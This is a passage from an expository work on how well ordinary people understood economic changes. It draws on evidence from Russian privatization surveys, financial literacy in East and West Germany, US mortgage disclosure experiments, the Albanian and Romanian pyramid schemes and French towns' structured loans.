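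Russians seem to have known who was responsible for the policy but not who was responsible for what happened to their own vouchers. Chubais became one of the most hated men in the country, and McLaughlin reports that people named their ginger cats after him or called them "Voucher". Maslov could have named the minister who designed the program, but he had no idea who had his family's shares.

### The verdict twelve years later

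In 2006 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development ran the Life in Transition Survey, which covered about 1,000 people in each of 28 post-communist countries. Interviewers asked what should happen to most privatized companies and offered four answers. Irina Denisova, Markus Eller, Timothy Frye and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya have analyzed the replies several times, and they have not always counted them the same way:

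| Answer | Share | Wanted revision? (2007 analysis) | Wanted revision? (2009 analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them with their owners, with no change | 19% | No | No |
| Leave them with their owners if the owners pay what they are worth | 35% | Yes | No |
| Renationalize them and keep them | 29% | Yes | Yes |
| Renationalize them and sell them again more openly | 17% | Yes | Yes |

Denisova, Eller and colleagues could therefore report in *Who Wants to Revise Privatization and Why?* (2007) that over 80% of people wanted to revise privatization, and in *Who Wants To Revise Privatization?* (2009) that 46.7% did. Both figures are correct. Most people wanted something done, but about half of all respondents chose an answer that would leave companies in private hands after the owners had paid up or the state had held a fairer sale. Fewer than a third wanted the state to keep the companies.

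The researchers used these answers to work out why people objected. People who want the state to keep the companies presumably prefer state property, while those who want the owners to pay, or want a new sale, accept private property but think the first round was unfair. The statistical method estimates how a fact about a person changes the chance of each answer. For example, each extra year of wage cuts or unpaid wages made a person 0.6 percentage points less likely to choose "no change". Since everyone had to choose one of the four answers, the other three together must have become 0.6 points more likely. If most of that increase went to the two answers that kept private owners, the researchers took perceived unfairness to be the main reason for objecting.

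In the 2007 analysis, older people and those in low-skilled jobs mostly objected because they preferred state property. People who had suffered hardship, or had worked for the state for many years, mostly objected because they thought privatization was unfair. Denisova, Eller and colleagues later revised part of this, concluding in *Everyone Hates Privatization, but Why?* (2011) that hardship led people to object for both reasons. The link between hardship and perceived unfairness is also less personal than it looks. Whole towns tended to suffer together, so the link disappeared when the 2007 analysis compared people only with others in the same small area.

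A single answer is weak evidence of a person's motives. A woman who thought that crooks had stolen her factory, and that any new sale would also be crooked, might tell the interviewer that the state should keep it. The researchers would then count her as preferring state property. They acknowledge that they cannot tell what people who gave this answer thought about fairness.

The 2007 analysis says that the effects of privatization are difficult to identify "even for knowledgeable citizens", because governments introduced it along with many other reforms and its results took years to appear. It suggests that people relied on their own experience instead. That would be a less reliable shortcut than the one Lupia's California voters used. Like Dewey's farmers, a Russian who lost a job in 1993 could not easily identify the cause, which might have been privatization, inflation or the end of Soviet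 trade.

People with more education were more likely to think privatization unfair, and the researchers presume this is because they knew more about how it had happened. This remains a guess, because the survey included no factual questions about privatization. Later rounds, in 2010, 2016 and 2022–23, again measured people's opinions of markets and democracy, which do not show how well people understood them either. Researchers have, however, tested East Germans' financial knowledge directly.

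The method of privatization made little difference to public support. If confusion over vouchers had done lasting damage, people in countries that used them should have been more hostile to privatization than people elsewhere. The 2009 analysis found no such general pattern, although it cautions that a label such as "voucher" only crudely describes what each country did.

### Where skills divided opinion

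The 2009 analysis tested whether people with skills that pay well in a market economy were happier with privatization. It counted entrepreneurs and self-employed people (7% of the sample) and professionals and senior managers (10%) as skilled. Across all the countries, people in these groups were four or five percentage points less likely than others to want companies taken from their owners.

The results differed greatly between countries. In countries such as Uzbekistan, where almost nothing limited the ruler's power, the researchers estimated that about 70% of both skilled and unskilled people wanted to take companies away from their owners. In countries with the strongest limits on their leaders, the estimates were about 40% for unskilled people and 25% for skilled people. Where leaders faced no more limits than in Russia, the gap between the two groups was too small to distinguish from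 chance. The researchers found a similar pattern when they ranked countries by the quality of their regulation. In Estonia, which ranked highest, 35% of unskilled people and 15% of skilled people wanted privatization revised.

Their explanation is that entrepreneurs gain much more from a market economy when officials cannot take the profits. They had also considered that democracies might narrow the gap by taxing the winners to help the losers, but the gap was wider in democracies.

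They also describe privatization as a "hard" (technically complicated) issue, and find it interesting that people nevertheless judged it in line with their own interests. People could do this without understanding privatization well, because they could notice that their lives had improved without knowing which policy was responsible. The same pattern could also appear if better newspapers helped people in democracies work out how privatization had affected them. The survey included no factual questions, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. With at most 27 countries in the comparison, it is also hard to separate the effect of democracy from other differences between countries such as Estonia and Uzbekistan.

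Fear may also have affected some of the answers. Yurchak told Meduza that Russians asked about the war in Ukraine treat a pollster as a representative of a repressive state, and that most refuse to respond. People in Uzbekistan in 2006 had similar reasons to be careful. The researchers repeated their analysis without Uzbekistan and Belarus, the two most authoritarian countries, and got similar results.

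Belarus and Estonia had among the highest shares of people who wanted to leave privatized companies alone, at 47% and 44%. These answers need careful interpretation, because Estonia had sold nearly everything and Belarus had sold very little, so people were giving the same answer about very different situations.

### Courts, votes and strikes

People who felt cheated by privatization might have given up on challenging anything, but they could still vote. In a referendum in April 1993, after a year of soaring prices, 53% of Russians who voted approved of the government's economic policies. Interviewers for the New Russia Barometer asked people who hadn't voted why they stayed at home. The possible answers included "Would not make any difference" and "Didn't understand what it was about", which turnout figures alone can't distinguish.

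Kathryn Hendley, a scholar of law and politics, has studied whether ordinary Russians gave up on the courts. Russians told pollsters that they did not trust the courts, yet they brought millions of cases a year, and the number grew. For *Everyday Law in Russia* (2017), Hendley sat in on hearings, used survey data and talked with people about common problems, such as a leak from the apartment upstairs. Most preferred to settle with the neighbor. They avoided court mainly because a lawsuit takes time and sours relations, reasons people also give in countries with much better courts.

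Hendley found that judges generally followed the law in everyday disputes, such as those over debts and unpaid wages, but in cases that mattered to powerful people, somebody might tell the judge how to rule. Many Russians knew the difference and used the courts when they had a decent chance. This shows a very good practical understanding of the courts. It resembles what Yurchak saw in the Komsomol, where people also knew what they could get out of the institution without believing all its official claims.

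So Russians did not give up on contesting wrongs in general. Hendley's evidence comes mostly from the 2000s, though, and from disputes in which it was obvious whom to sue, such as a leak from the apartment upstairs. Maslov would have had to find a construction firm that had stopped answering, prove that he owned part of it and show that somebody had broken the law. An ordinary lawsuit also could not have changed the rules that gave employees 51% of a factory.

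The political scientist Debra Javeline tested more directly whether knowing whom to blame leads people to act. By 1998 millions of Russian workers had gone months without pay. Their managers blamed the government, the government blamed managers and regional officials, and everyone could blame customers who had not paid their bills. Javeline surveyed about 2,000 Russians that year for *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003). Most had not protested, but those who blamed somebody specific were more likely to have done so than those who blamed everyone or could not say who was at fault. This is some of the best evidence from the period that understanding who is responsible affects whether people protest. It doesn't prove that blame came first, since protesters may have learned whom to blame from organizers at the rallies.

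## Experiments on how understanding is gained: German reunification and US mortgage forms

Some German surveys, unlike the Life in Transition Survey, asked questions about money that had right answers. Researchers used them to compare people who had lived under communism with people who had not, and the results give some idea of how long it takes to learn a new system. An American experiment on mortgage paperwork dealt with how clearly companies have to explain what they are selling, which governments can change faster.

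### One country with two pasts

Germany was two states from 1949 to 1990. In communist East Germany, the state set wages and guaranteed jobs, and prices hardly moved. Families could have a savings account or a life insurance policy, but they could not buy shares, and the only consumer loans were for newlyweds furnishing a home. They had little reason to learn how inflation reduces the value of savings, or why investing all their money in one company is risky. Then, within months, East Germany adopted the West's currency, laws, and pension and banking systems.

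Economists treat German reunification as a natural experiment, an event that sorts people into groups roughly as a researcher would. To find out how fast people learn new institutions, a researcher would ideally change all the institutions of a randomly chosen half of a population overnight and leave the other half alone. Reunification came fairly close to this. Few people expected it, so East Germans had not prepared for it, and nobody thinks their level of financial knowledge caused it. West Germans kept their old institutions, so they serve as the comparison group.

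The usual test of financial literacy has three questions, which the economists Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell wrote for an American survey in 2004. Davoli and Hou, in *Financial Literacy and Socialist Education*, give the German central bank's version, which goes roughly like this:

1. You leave €100 in a savings account for five years at 2% interest a year. Will you end up with more than €102, exactly €102 or less?
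2. Your savings earn 1% a year and inflation is 2%. After a year, will they buy more than today, the same or less?
3. Are shares in a single company less risky than a fund that holds shares in similar companies?

The right answers are "more", "less" and "no". Someone guessing at random would get all three right about once in 18 tries (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2).

Bucher-Koenen and Lamla (2014), in *The Long Shadow of Socialism*, found that East Germans still did worse about 20 years after reunification. An earlier version of the paper, included in the dissertation *From Information to Informed Decision* (Lamla, 2014), reports a 2009 survey of 973 people. In the West, 58% answered all three questions correctly, compared with 45% in the East. On four advanced questions, the figures were 33% and 19%.

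The researchers calculated how East Germans, who earned and owned less, would have done with West Germans' incomes, education and other characteristics. Most of the gap remained, even though richer people tend to score higher. In contrast, *Financial Literacy and Private Old-age Provision in Germany* found that East and West Germans did equally well after allowing for income, wealth and education, so the cause of the gap is much less settled than its existence.

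Some groups had caught up by 2009, though not always the ones the researchers expected. East German women did about as well as West German women, possibly because most women in the East had been used to earning their own money. People who had gone to school in the East and moved to the West did even better. Lamla reports that 69% of them got all three questions right, compared with 57% of other people in the West and 54% of those schooled in the East who stayed there. The people who moved may have learned a lot from living among West Germans, but they also tended to be younger and better educated, and might have learned quickly anywhere.

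University graduates in the East had not caught up, with 64% getting everything right against 81% in the West. The researchers had expected graduates to learn fastest because they had the most to gain. Some of these groups were very small, so the comparisons are rough.

### Thirty years of catching up

The 2009 survey cannot show how fast East Germans had learned, because nobody gave them the test in 1990. They may have started far behind and learned most of what they needed in a few years, or started slightly behind and learned little. Later surveys show what happened after 2009, and the newest figures, from 2021, are in *Financial literacy, stock market participation, and financial wellbeing in Germany* (Bucher-Koenen, Janssen and colleagues, 2024).

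| Survey | All three right, West | All three right, East | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 58% | 45% | 13 | Lamla |
| 2010–11 | 61.3% | 54.0% | 7.3 | Davoli and Hou |
| 2014 | 64.2% | 60.5% | 3.7 | Davoli and Hou |
| 2021 | 63.5% | 55.2% | 8.3 | Bucher-Koenen and colleagues |

The gap between East and West Germans seemed to shrink until 2014, when it was too small to distinguish from chance, but then it widened again, which suggests that East Germans were not catching up steadily. Some of this movement probably comes from differences between the surveys. The 2009 survey was separate from the other three, and in 2021 interviewers asked only half of the households the question about risk. East German women, who seemed to have caught up in 2009, were also behind again in 2021, when 47.5% of them answered every question correctly, compared with 56.9% of women in the West.

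By 2021, education made far more difference than which side of the old border people lived on. That year, 37% of Germans with the least education answered all three questions correctly, compared with 76% of university graduates.

People's knowledge seems to depend partly on what they had lived through. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues found that people who had lived in East Germany in 1989, where prices barely changed, were less likely to get the inflation question right more than 30 years later. Where they lived in 2021 made no clear difference. Ogburn's theory predicts this kind of lag, but it fits the youngest East Germans less well. Those aged 35 and under in 2021 never knew the old rules, yet they were about 10 points behind West Germans of the same age.

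Davoli and Hou suspected that East German schools were part of the problem. The schools spent over a tenth of their time on socialist education, and it was a declared aim of the system to form a "socialist personality". To test the idea, they used the 2014 survey to measure the East-West gap among people old enough to have gone to school before the Berlin Wall fell. They then subtracted the gap among people who had been too young:

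effect of socialist schooling = (older East − older West) − (younger East − younger West)

The subtraction removes anything that affects East Germans of all ages equally, such as a weaker regional economy. After it, older East Germans were still 13 to 20 percentage points less likely to get all three answers right. The effect was largest when "older" meant at least 18 in 1989.

But an East German who was 40 when the Wall fell had gone to school under communism and then spent two decades in a state job, with nothing to invest in. The method cannot separate the effect of the lessons from that of the rest of life under communism, and Davoli and Hou acknowledge that they cannot fully separate schooling from differences between generations. East German schools also taught more mathematics and science than western ones, which should have helped with the question about interest. And the East Germans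 who were 35 or under in 2021 had started school after reunification, so socialist lessons cannot explain why they were behind, unless their parents had passed something on.

### Were East and West alike to begin with?

Most of these comparisons assume that East and West Germans would have been much alike without communism. The economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann challenged this in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020). They found that the regions already differed before the Second World War, for example in how many people were working class and how many women had jobs. The occupying armies then treated the regions differently, and about a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

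People who leave a country usually differ from those who stay. If those who left East Germany knew more about business than those who stayed, people in the East would have scored lower on a financial quiz in 2009 even if both states had shared the same institutions. Communism was also not the only reason East German women had the jobs that may have helped them keep up with West German women.

Davoli and Hou's subtraction partly addresses this objection, because a lasting difference between the regions should also appear among younger East Germans. A plain comparison between East and West, such as the 13-point gap of 2009, doesn't address it. That gap is therefore good evidence that East Germans knew less, but poor evidence of how much communism or the speed of reunification contributed.

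### Buying first

East Germans started using the new financial products long before anyone tested what they knew about them. Fuchs-Schündeln and Haliassos (2019), in *Participation Following Sudden Access*, used a large yearly survey to follow households from 1991 to 2009. In 1991, the first full year after reunification, 12.5% of East German households already owned stocks or bonds. This was about half the western rate, so East Germans appeared to be holding back.

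The researchers estimated how West Germans' income, age, education, family and other characteristics affected their chance of owning securities. They then used this pattern to predict how many East Germans would own securities if they behaved like West Germans in the same circumstances. The prediction was close to the actual figure from the first year. East Germans owned fewer securities mainly because they had less money.

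East Germans took to borrowing even more readily. By 1997, when the survey began to cover consumer loans, eastern households were over nine percentage points more likely than western ones to be paying one off, and their circumstances did not explain the difference. This may be partly because they had begun to compare themselves with richer West Germans. Repayments took up about the same share of borrowers' income in both regions, so there was no sign of a disaster. East Germans did not change everything quickly, though, and gave up their old savings accounts and life insurance only gradually.

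This suggests that people can use a new institution long before they understand it. It isn't proof, because nobody tested the buyers of 1991, who may have been the best-informed people in the East. In the 2021 survey, 76.5% of stock owners got all three basic questions right, compared with 57.4% of people without stocks. Nearly a quarter of stock owners therefore got at least one wrong, even though the survey questioned the person who knew most about each family's finances.

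East Germans had help that most newcomers to capitalism did not. Fuchs-Schündeln and Haliassos stress that the banks selling to them were experienced and hoped to keep them as customers, and a search of reports from the time found no evidence of fraud aimed at East Germans. Russians with privatization vouchers, by contrast, had to choose among investment funds as new as the vouchers. The good results in East Germany may therefore be due as much to how the sellers behaved as to how well the buyers understood what they were buying.

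People can also understand a product and refuse to buy it. Laudenbach, Malmendier and Niessen-Ruenzi studied about 200,000 customers of a German broker between 2004 and 2012 (*The Long-Lasting Effects of Experiencing Communism on Attitudes towards Financial Markets*, 2020). East Germans were 15.6 percentage points less likely than West Germans to own stocks. Wealth, income and financial literacy did not explain the difference, but East Germans more often said that investing in stocks was immoral. The gap was larger among people who lived in the same municipality as an Olympic champion, and smaller in places that had suffered heavy pollution under communism. The researchers argue that people with happier memories of East Germany held on to more of its teaching about capitalism.

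These results are hard to reconcile with the quick take-up after 1990. But the two studies cover different people and mostly different years, and Fuchs-Schündeln and Haliassos also found East Germans falling behind comparable West Germans after 2005. Whether or not the findings conflict, ownership is a poor substitute for a test of understanding, as it was with Russian vouchers.

### A clearer mortgage form

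While East Germans had to learn a whole economy, an American homebuyer in 2005 only had to understand one loan. Since the 1970s, federal law had required lenders to explain loans in writing, and borrowers received a Truth in Lending statement about the cost of the credit and a Good Faith Estimate of the fees. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, a study for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) tested how much borrowers understood from these documents.

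They began by interviewing 36 people in Maryland who had taken out a mortgage in the previous four months. The interviewers asked about the loan and checked the answers against the borrower's papers. Most people arrived happy with their mortgages, but many became less happy as the interview went on. Some had loans that cost far more than they believed. Others had agreed to pay a penalty if they paid off the loan early, and a few seem to have found this out during the interview. Several of these people had spent a lot of time comparing offers. Others had relied on the loan officer or broker selling the loan to explain its terms.

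The main experiment took place in late 2005 with 819 recent borrowers in 12 locations across the country. About half had borrowed from subprime lenders, which mostly served people with weaker credit. Everyone looked at paperwork for made-up loans and answered questions such as how much the borrower owed and which of two loans was cheaper. Half used the existing documents, while the other half used a new three-page form that the researchers had designed, with all the main costs on the first page in plain language.

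People with the old documents answered 61% of the questions correctly, and people with the new form answered 80%. The average hides large differences between questions:

| What people had to work out | Wrong with old documents | Wrong with new form |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Why the interest rate and the APR can differ | 79% | 59% |
| Whether the loan included charges for optional insurance | 74% | 30% |
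| Whether refinancing in two years would bring a penalty | 68% | 44% |
| The loan amount | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| Whether a large "balloon" payment was due, and how much | 30% | 30% |

(The APR, or annual percentage rate, combines the interest with certain fees in a single yearly rate.)

Half of these recent borrowers could not find the loan amount. The Truth in Lending statement gave an "amount financed" instead, which leaves out some fees paid in advance. Someone who borrowed $200,000 and paid $5,000 in such fees would see $195,000. The Good Faith Estimate did show the correct figure, because the researchers had used an improved version of the form, as many lenders did, but people still picked the wrong one. A borrower whose lender did only what the law required would have had an even harder time.

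The new form helped more with complicated loans. For a simple loan, people got 66% right with the old documents and 82% with the new form. For a loan with features such as a balloon payment and optional insurance, they got 56% and 78%. Subprime borrowers did almost as well as the others with the old documents (59.6% against 62.0%) and gained about as much from the new form, so it is hard to blame the confusion on one kind of customer.

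People made far fewer errors when a better mortgage form reduced the work, so the errors seem to have come more from the effort of learning the terms than from a lack of interest in them. Downs would expect people to take some trouble over their own mortgages, so the number of errors counts less against his theory than it first appears to.

The form helped people find figures more than it helped them understand how the loan worked. It nearly eliminated mistakes about up-front charges just by showing a clear total on the first page. Most people still could not say why the interest rate and the APR might differ, which requires knowing how lenders calculate them. The balloon payment was an exception. It was also a figure on the page, and the researchers had deliberately highlighted it, but 30% of people missed it with either form. Designers evidently have to test a form on people to find out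 which parts of it work.

Adding information can even do harm. In an earlier FTC experiment published in 2004, researchers showed borrowers how much a mortgage broker would earn from a loan. Many borrowers then chose a more expensive loan from a lender that did not have to show such a figure.

The 2005 experiment made the task easier than real life in some ways, because the borrowers had no salesperson rushing them and did not risk losing a house they wanted. It also tested only fixed-rate loans. Many subprime borrowers at the time had loans whose payments would jump after two or three years, and the form would have needed extra pages for these loans that nobody had yet tested. The experiment also did not show whether people who understood a loan better would get a cheaper one.

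### The official forms of 2015

The FTC could publish a better form but could not make lenders use it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave that power to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and told it to combine the two sets of documents. The bureau and its design firm, Kleimann Communication Group, tested drafts on borrowers and lenders in several cities and revised them after each round. In 2013 they reported a larger test with 858 people, in which those who used the new forms answered 29% more questions correctly than those who used the old ones. The rise from 61% to 80% in the FTC's experiment is a 31% increase, so two agencies with different designs achieved similar improvements.

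Lenders had to start using the new forms in October 2015. A borrower now gets a three-page Loan Estimate within three business days of applying, and a five-page Closing Disclosure at least three business days before signing. The two have similar layouts, so the borrower can check whether anything has changed. In a 2020 review, the CFPB concluded that the forms had made it easier to find and compare terms, but the evidence on whether people shopped around more was inconclusive.

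In the ten years since the FTC's experiment, subprime lending had boomed and collapsed, and millions of Americans had lost their homes. Regulators had known about the problem and had a promising remedy while the problem was still getting worse, unlike the people in Collingridge's dilemma. Better forms might have spared some borrowers an unpleasant surprise about their loans, though they would not have prevented the crash on their own.

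### Sellers who profit from complexity

A regulator who simplifies a form is often working against the people who design the product. Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée studied this in *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), using descriptions of 55,000 structured products that banks in 17 European countries had sold to ordinary savers. A structured product is an investment whose return follows a formula. For instance, a bank might pay 8% a year if a share index never falls by more than 30%, and otherwise pay back less than the saver put in.

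Célérier and Vallée measured complexity by counting the features in each formula, such as conditions, caps and early endings. They recorded the "headline rate", the return in the best case. For a sample of products, they estimated what the investment was worth on the day of sale and compared this with its price. Products with higher headline rates tended to be more complex and riskier, and banks made more profit on them. Banks also offered more of them when interest rates were low and savers were looking for a better return.

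We would expect this pattern if savers notice the 8% and overlook the conditions, but it does not prove that banks add conditions to confuse people. A complicated formula may suit some savers, and the researchers did not test what buyers understood. The pattern also means that better explanations may not keep up with new products. If a new form helps people understand this year's products, a bank can earn more next year by selling something that the form does not describe well. The East Germans of 1991 were lucky in this respect, because their banks were selling products that western customers had used for years.

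### One loan at a time

The mortgage forms can also help borrowers understand who is responsible, at least for their own loans. The last page of the Closing Disclosure names the lender, the broker and others involved, and tells the borrower where to complain, much like the notices that mill owners had to display after 1844.

The mortgage forms and the German test mostly cover a household's own money. Someone could answer all three German questions correctly without knowing who supervises banks or how to object to a banking rule. A homebuyer with a perfect score in the FTC's experiment would have known what they owed each month, but not what happened to the loan after a bank bundled it with thousands of others into a mortgage security. Because the form described only one loan, it did not show the danger in 2006 that a great many borrowers would stop paying at the same time.

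## Case studies of finance that participants said they did not understand

After a financial product fails, the people who bought or sold it often say they did not understand it. This may be true, but they also have a reason to say it, because misunderstanding a risk looks less blameworthy than ignoring it. The right remedy depends on which they did. A clearer form, like the one the FTC tested on mortgage borrowers, helps people who are confused, but it does little for a mayor who would rather not know the risks. Researchers have studied both what people did and what they said afterwards in Albania, Romania, France and the United States.

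### Albania's pyramid schemes

A pyramid scheme pays its early investors with money from later ones. Suppose a company promises 10% a month and invests nothing. A hundred people deposit $1,000 each and withdraw only the interest. The company pays out $10,000 a month, so after ten months it has spent the $100,000 and still owes depositors that amount. If another hundred people then deposit $1,000 each, the company has to pay interest on $200,000, and the new money lasts five months. The next hundred people's money lasts just over three. The company needs new depositors faster and faster, and when they stop coming, everyone who is still in loses their deposit. Until then the interest arrives on time, so depositors can't tell from their payments that anything is wrong.

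Albanians had little experience that might have warned them about pyramid schemes. The communist government had abolished almost all private property, and when it fell in 1991 most people had never dealt with a market. The three state banks held 90% of deposits, and a payment between them could take more than two weeks. *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (Jarvis 2000) describes how an informal credit market grew up alongside these banks. It included honest lenders as well as companies that took deposits and invested the money themselves.

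The largest of these companies, VEFA, owned supermarkets, restaurants and a cruise ship. Many Albanians also believed that such companies were smuggling goods into Yugoslavia in defiance of United Nations sanctions, which would have explained how they could pay 4% or 5% a month. The United Nations suspended the sanctions at the end of 1995. The companies then raised their rates to 6% a month, and to 8% before the parliamentary election of May 1996. New companies with no real investments offered more. By November one called Xhafferi was promising to triple deposits in three months, and Sude, which a shoe factory worker had started as a lottery, was promising to double them in two. People sold their homes to invest, and so many farmers sold their animals that, according to one resident, Tirana smelled and sounded like a slaughterhouse.

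Jarvis, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that about two-thirds of Albania's population invested in the pyramid schemes, and that the companies owed them the equivalent of almost half the country's GDP. A table in Jarvis's longer paper, *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (2000), puts depositors at 51% of the population and the debts at 64% of GDP. The second debt figure is higher because it counts the $1.7 billion owed when the companies collapsed, rather than the $1.2 billion owed that November.

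Depositors made different mistakes. Some were gullible. Others thought that the government or organized crime stood behind the companies and would keep the money coming. A third group understood the mechanism fairly well and doubted that the schemes could last, but gambled that they could get out in time. The belief in hidden profits was not stupid, since even the IMF at first took the companies for a useful part of the informal credit market and did not recognize them for what they were until mid-1996. Finding out more could also be dangerous. An IMF consultant who posed as an investor in 1995 was quickly warned that this was not safe.

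Albanian officials had less excuse, because from the beginning of 1996 the central bank governor wrote to the government every month about the interest rates on offer and what they implied. A law passed that February allowed only banks to take household deposits, but the chief prosecutor decided that it did not apply to these companies, and the justice ministry refused to interpret it. Several of the companies had given money to the ruling party's election campaign. In November, when the first schemes were already in trouble, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament accepted medals in honor of VEFA's fifth anniversary.

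The IMF and the World Bank warned the president in August and September. The finance minister warned the public in October, but the government distinguished between "pure pyramid schemes" and companies with real investments, which made the largest companies sound safe. Albanian newspapers accused the IMF of trying to close the country's most successful firms. The government then appointed a committee of academics to investigate, but it never met.

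Sude stopped paying on 19 November 1996. When it and a much larger company, Gjallica, declared bankruptcy in January, riots broke out, especially in the southern city of Vlore, where Gjallica was based. By March most soldiers and police had deserted, looters had taken almost a million weapons from the armories, and the government had resigned. About 2,000 people died in the violence.

The government had frozen the bank accounts of Xhafferi and Populli, two of the companies with the fewest political connections, early enough for depositors to get back about half of what they were owed. VEFA kept advertising on television during the worst of the fighting. Parliament passed a law letting foreign accountants take over the companies only after a new election in June, and the owners resisted with lawsuits and threats until March 1998. The accountants found that VEFA owed $250 million, not counting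 interest, and had assets worth perhaps $30 million, which hardly anyone outside the company could have calculated before then.

### How Caritas depositors explained their winnings

Romania had a similar scheme a few years earlier. In April 1992 a bookkeeper named Ion Stoica founded Caritas, which soon moved to the Transylvanian city of Cluj and promised depositors eight times their money in three months. The Independent's *Transylvanian cheat plots return* reports that 4 million Romanians put in about $1 billion.

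The company could not keep this promise for long if its only source of money was new deposits. Suppose 1,000 people make equal deposits, and the company spends each deposit as it arrives. To pay them after three months, it needs 8,000 new deposits. It needs 64,000 after six months and over 4 million after a year. Three months after that, it needs more depositors than Romania has people. The arithmetic is easy, but someone who thinks the company has another source of money has no reason to do it.

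The American anthropologist Katherine Verdery had studied Transylvanian villages since the 1970s and was doing fieldwork in the region while Caritas was paying out, so she could hear how people explained the money before they knew how the scheme would end. *Faith, Hope, and Caritas in the Land of the Pyramids* (Verdery 1995) opens with a passage that calls Caritas a "miracle" for "people crushed by hardship". Some of the people she met thought God had sent Stoica to help them. Others supposed that he had found very profitable investments or was laundering money for criminals. Still others thought that money simply grew in a market economy. They had heard for years that capitalists got rich without working, and they were used to large numbers because prices in Romania more than tripled in 1993. The sociologist Martha Lampland places the Caritas study among Verdery's work on what people imagined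 capitalism to be.

According to eMaramures' *18 mai 1994 patronul Ion Stoica anunta inchiderea jocului Caritas*, Stoica claimed to have discovered a secret mathematical formula that would multiply people's money and lift Romania out of poverty, and a local newspaper supported the company. Cluj's mayor, who led one of the parties in the governing coalition, also supported it. Istrate (2022) describes rumors that former secret police and Communist Party officials were on a shortlist for quick payments. A depositor who heard these rumors could conclude that powerful people had money in Caritas and would not let it fail.

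Like Lupia's California voters, the depositors judged something complicated by who supported it. But a politician's support for Caritas was not evidence that it had assets. Jarvis notes that most pyramid schemes have relied on a real or pretended connection with a government.

Fieldwork of this kind gives better evidence of how people reasoned than a count of deposits does, but it cannot show how common each explanation was. People may also give an anthropologist a more respectable reason than greed. Those who gave these explanations could still have been gambling. A villager could half believe in the formula, withdraw the original stake after three months and risk only the winnings.

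Stoica closed Caritas in May 1994, after months of missed payments. When police arrested him, some depositors had been on hunger strike in Cluj for two weeks, according to The Moscow Times' *Romanian Pyramid Arrest*, and the arrest did not satisfy them. They knew who had taken their money, but little was left to return. Appeals later cut Stoica's prison sentence for fraud to a year and a half, while the depositors' lawsuits against the company were still going on ten years after it closed.

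### French towns and the Swiss franc

The French officials who took out structured loans in the 2000s had far more experience of finance than Albanian farmers. A structured loan has a low fixed interest rate for the first few years, then a rate set by a formula linked to a market measure such as an exchange rate.

Pérignon and Vallée (2015), in an early draft of *The Political Economy of Financial Innovation*, give the terms of a real one. In 2006 the Rhône, the county around Lyon, borrowed €80 million until 2031. It paid 1.75% a year until 2013, when an ordinary loan would have cost about 4.5%, so it saved roughly €2.2 million a year. From 2014 the rate was

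Euribor − 0.8% + extra charge

Euribor is a standard rate at which banks lend to one another. The extra charge depended on how many Swiss francs a euro would buy:

extra charge = 1.40 ÷ (francs per euro) − 1, or zero if that is negative

For years a euro had bought around 1.5 francs or more, and at that level there was no extra charge. But investors bought francs during the financial crisis, and by December 2014 a euro bought only 1.20. The extra charge was then 1.40 ÷ 1.20 − 1, or 16.7%, and the total rate was about 16%. The contract set no maximum, so if a euro had bought one franc, the extra charge would have been 40%.

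In effect, the county had sold insurance against a rise in the franc. The low rate in the early years was the county's compensation for taking the risk. A finance official in Saint-Étienne, whose city had several such loans, told a reporter in 2010, "We are playing the dollar against the Swiss franc until 2042."

Voters could hardly have known about the risk, because French local governments did not have to disclose these contracts and their accounts showed only the interest paid that year. A dangerous loan therefore looked like a cheap one until the fixed-rate period ended. The law forbade local governments to borrow for day-to-day spending, which included interest, so a loan with a low initial rate helped them balance the budget without raising taxes or cutting spending.

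When the rates jumped, local politicians said they had not understood the risk. A deputy mayor of Saint-Étienne who had agreed to some of the loans told a parliamentary committee that a person without financial expertise could not read the information the city had received. *The Political Economy of Financial Innovation* (Pérignon and Vallée, 2016) tested this kind of claim with two datasets. The first was the records of the market's largest lender, Dexia, and covered more than 2,700 local governments and other public bodies and €23.7 billion of structured loans. The second listed all the debts of nearly 300 of the largest local governments, 72% of which had used structured loans.

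The loans followed the electoral calendar, and there is no obvious reason they would have done so if confusion were the main cause. Pérignon and Vallée compared municipalities and counties, which held elections in March 2008, with regions, hospitals and housing bodies, which did not. The first group was about 10% more likely to take out a structured loan in the months before the election than in the months after it, after adjusting for what the second group did. Municipalities without a long-ruling party were also more likely to use the loans than party strongholds.

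Among the large local governments, the most indebted quarter were also more than twice as likely to use structured loans as the least indebted quarter. Bad management could explain both the heavy borrowing and the bad contracts, so the researchers looked at towns that had suffered floods, which are expensive but not caused by bad management. The flooded towns had more debt, and the extra debt was associated with more use of structured loans.

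Pérignon and Vallée also argue that if politicians had been fooled, the least sophisticated should have used the loans most, yet larger towns and better-educated mayors used them more. The evidence on education is weaker than this suggests. Mayors who were farmers used the loans less, and senior civil servants used them more than junior ones, but white-collar mayors as a group hardly differed from the rest. Educated mayors may also not have known how to price a currency option, and larger towns may have used the loans more because bank salespeople concentrated on big towns with big debts.

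Their results fit poorly with the idea that politicians did not understand the loans at all. But a mayor could want a loan after understanding only that its rate would stay low until after the election, which was easy to see. The chance of a 16% rate was much harder to judge, and the mayor had little reason to find out. The banks had little reason to explain it, since they earned about 5% of the loan amount on top of their normal lending profit.

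In September 2011 the newspaper *Libération* published a leaked Dexia file of loans on its website, with a map. *Toxic Loans and the Entry of Extreme Candidates* (Daniele, Sartre and Vertier, 2018) counts 1,586 municipalities in the file. Before that month, hardly anyone in France had searched Google for "toxic loans".

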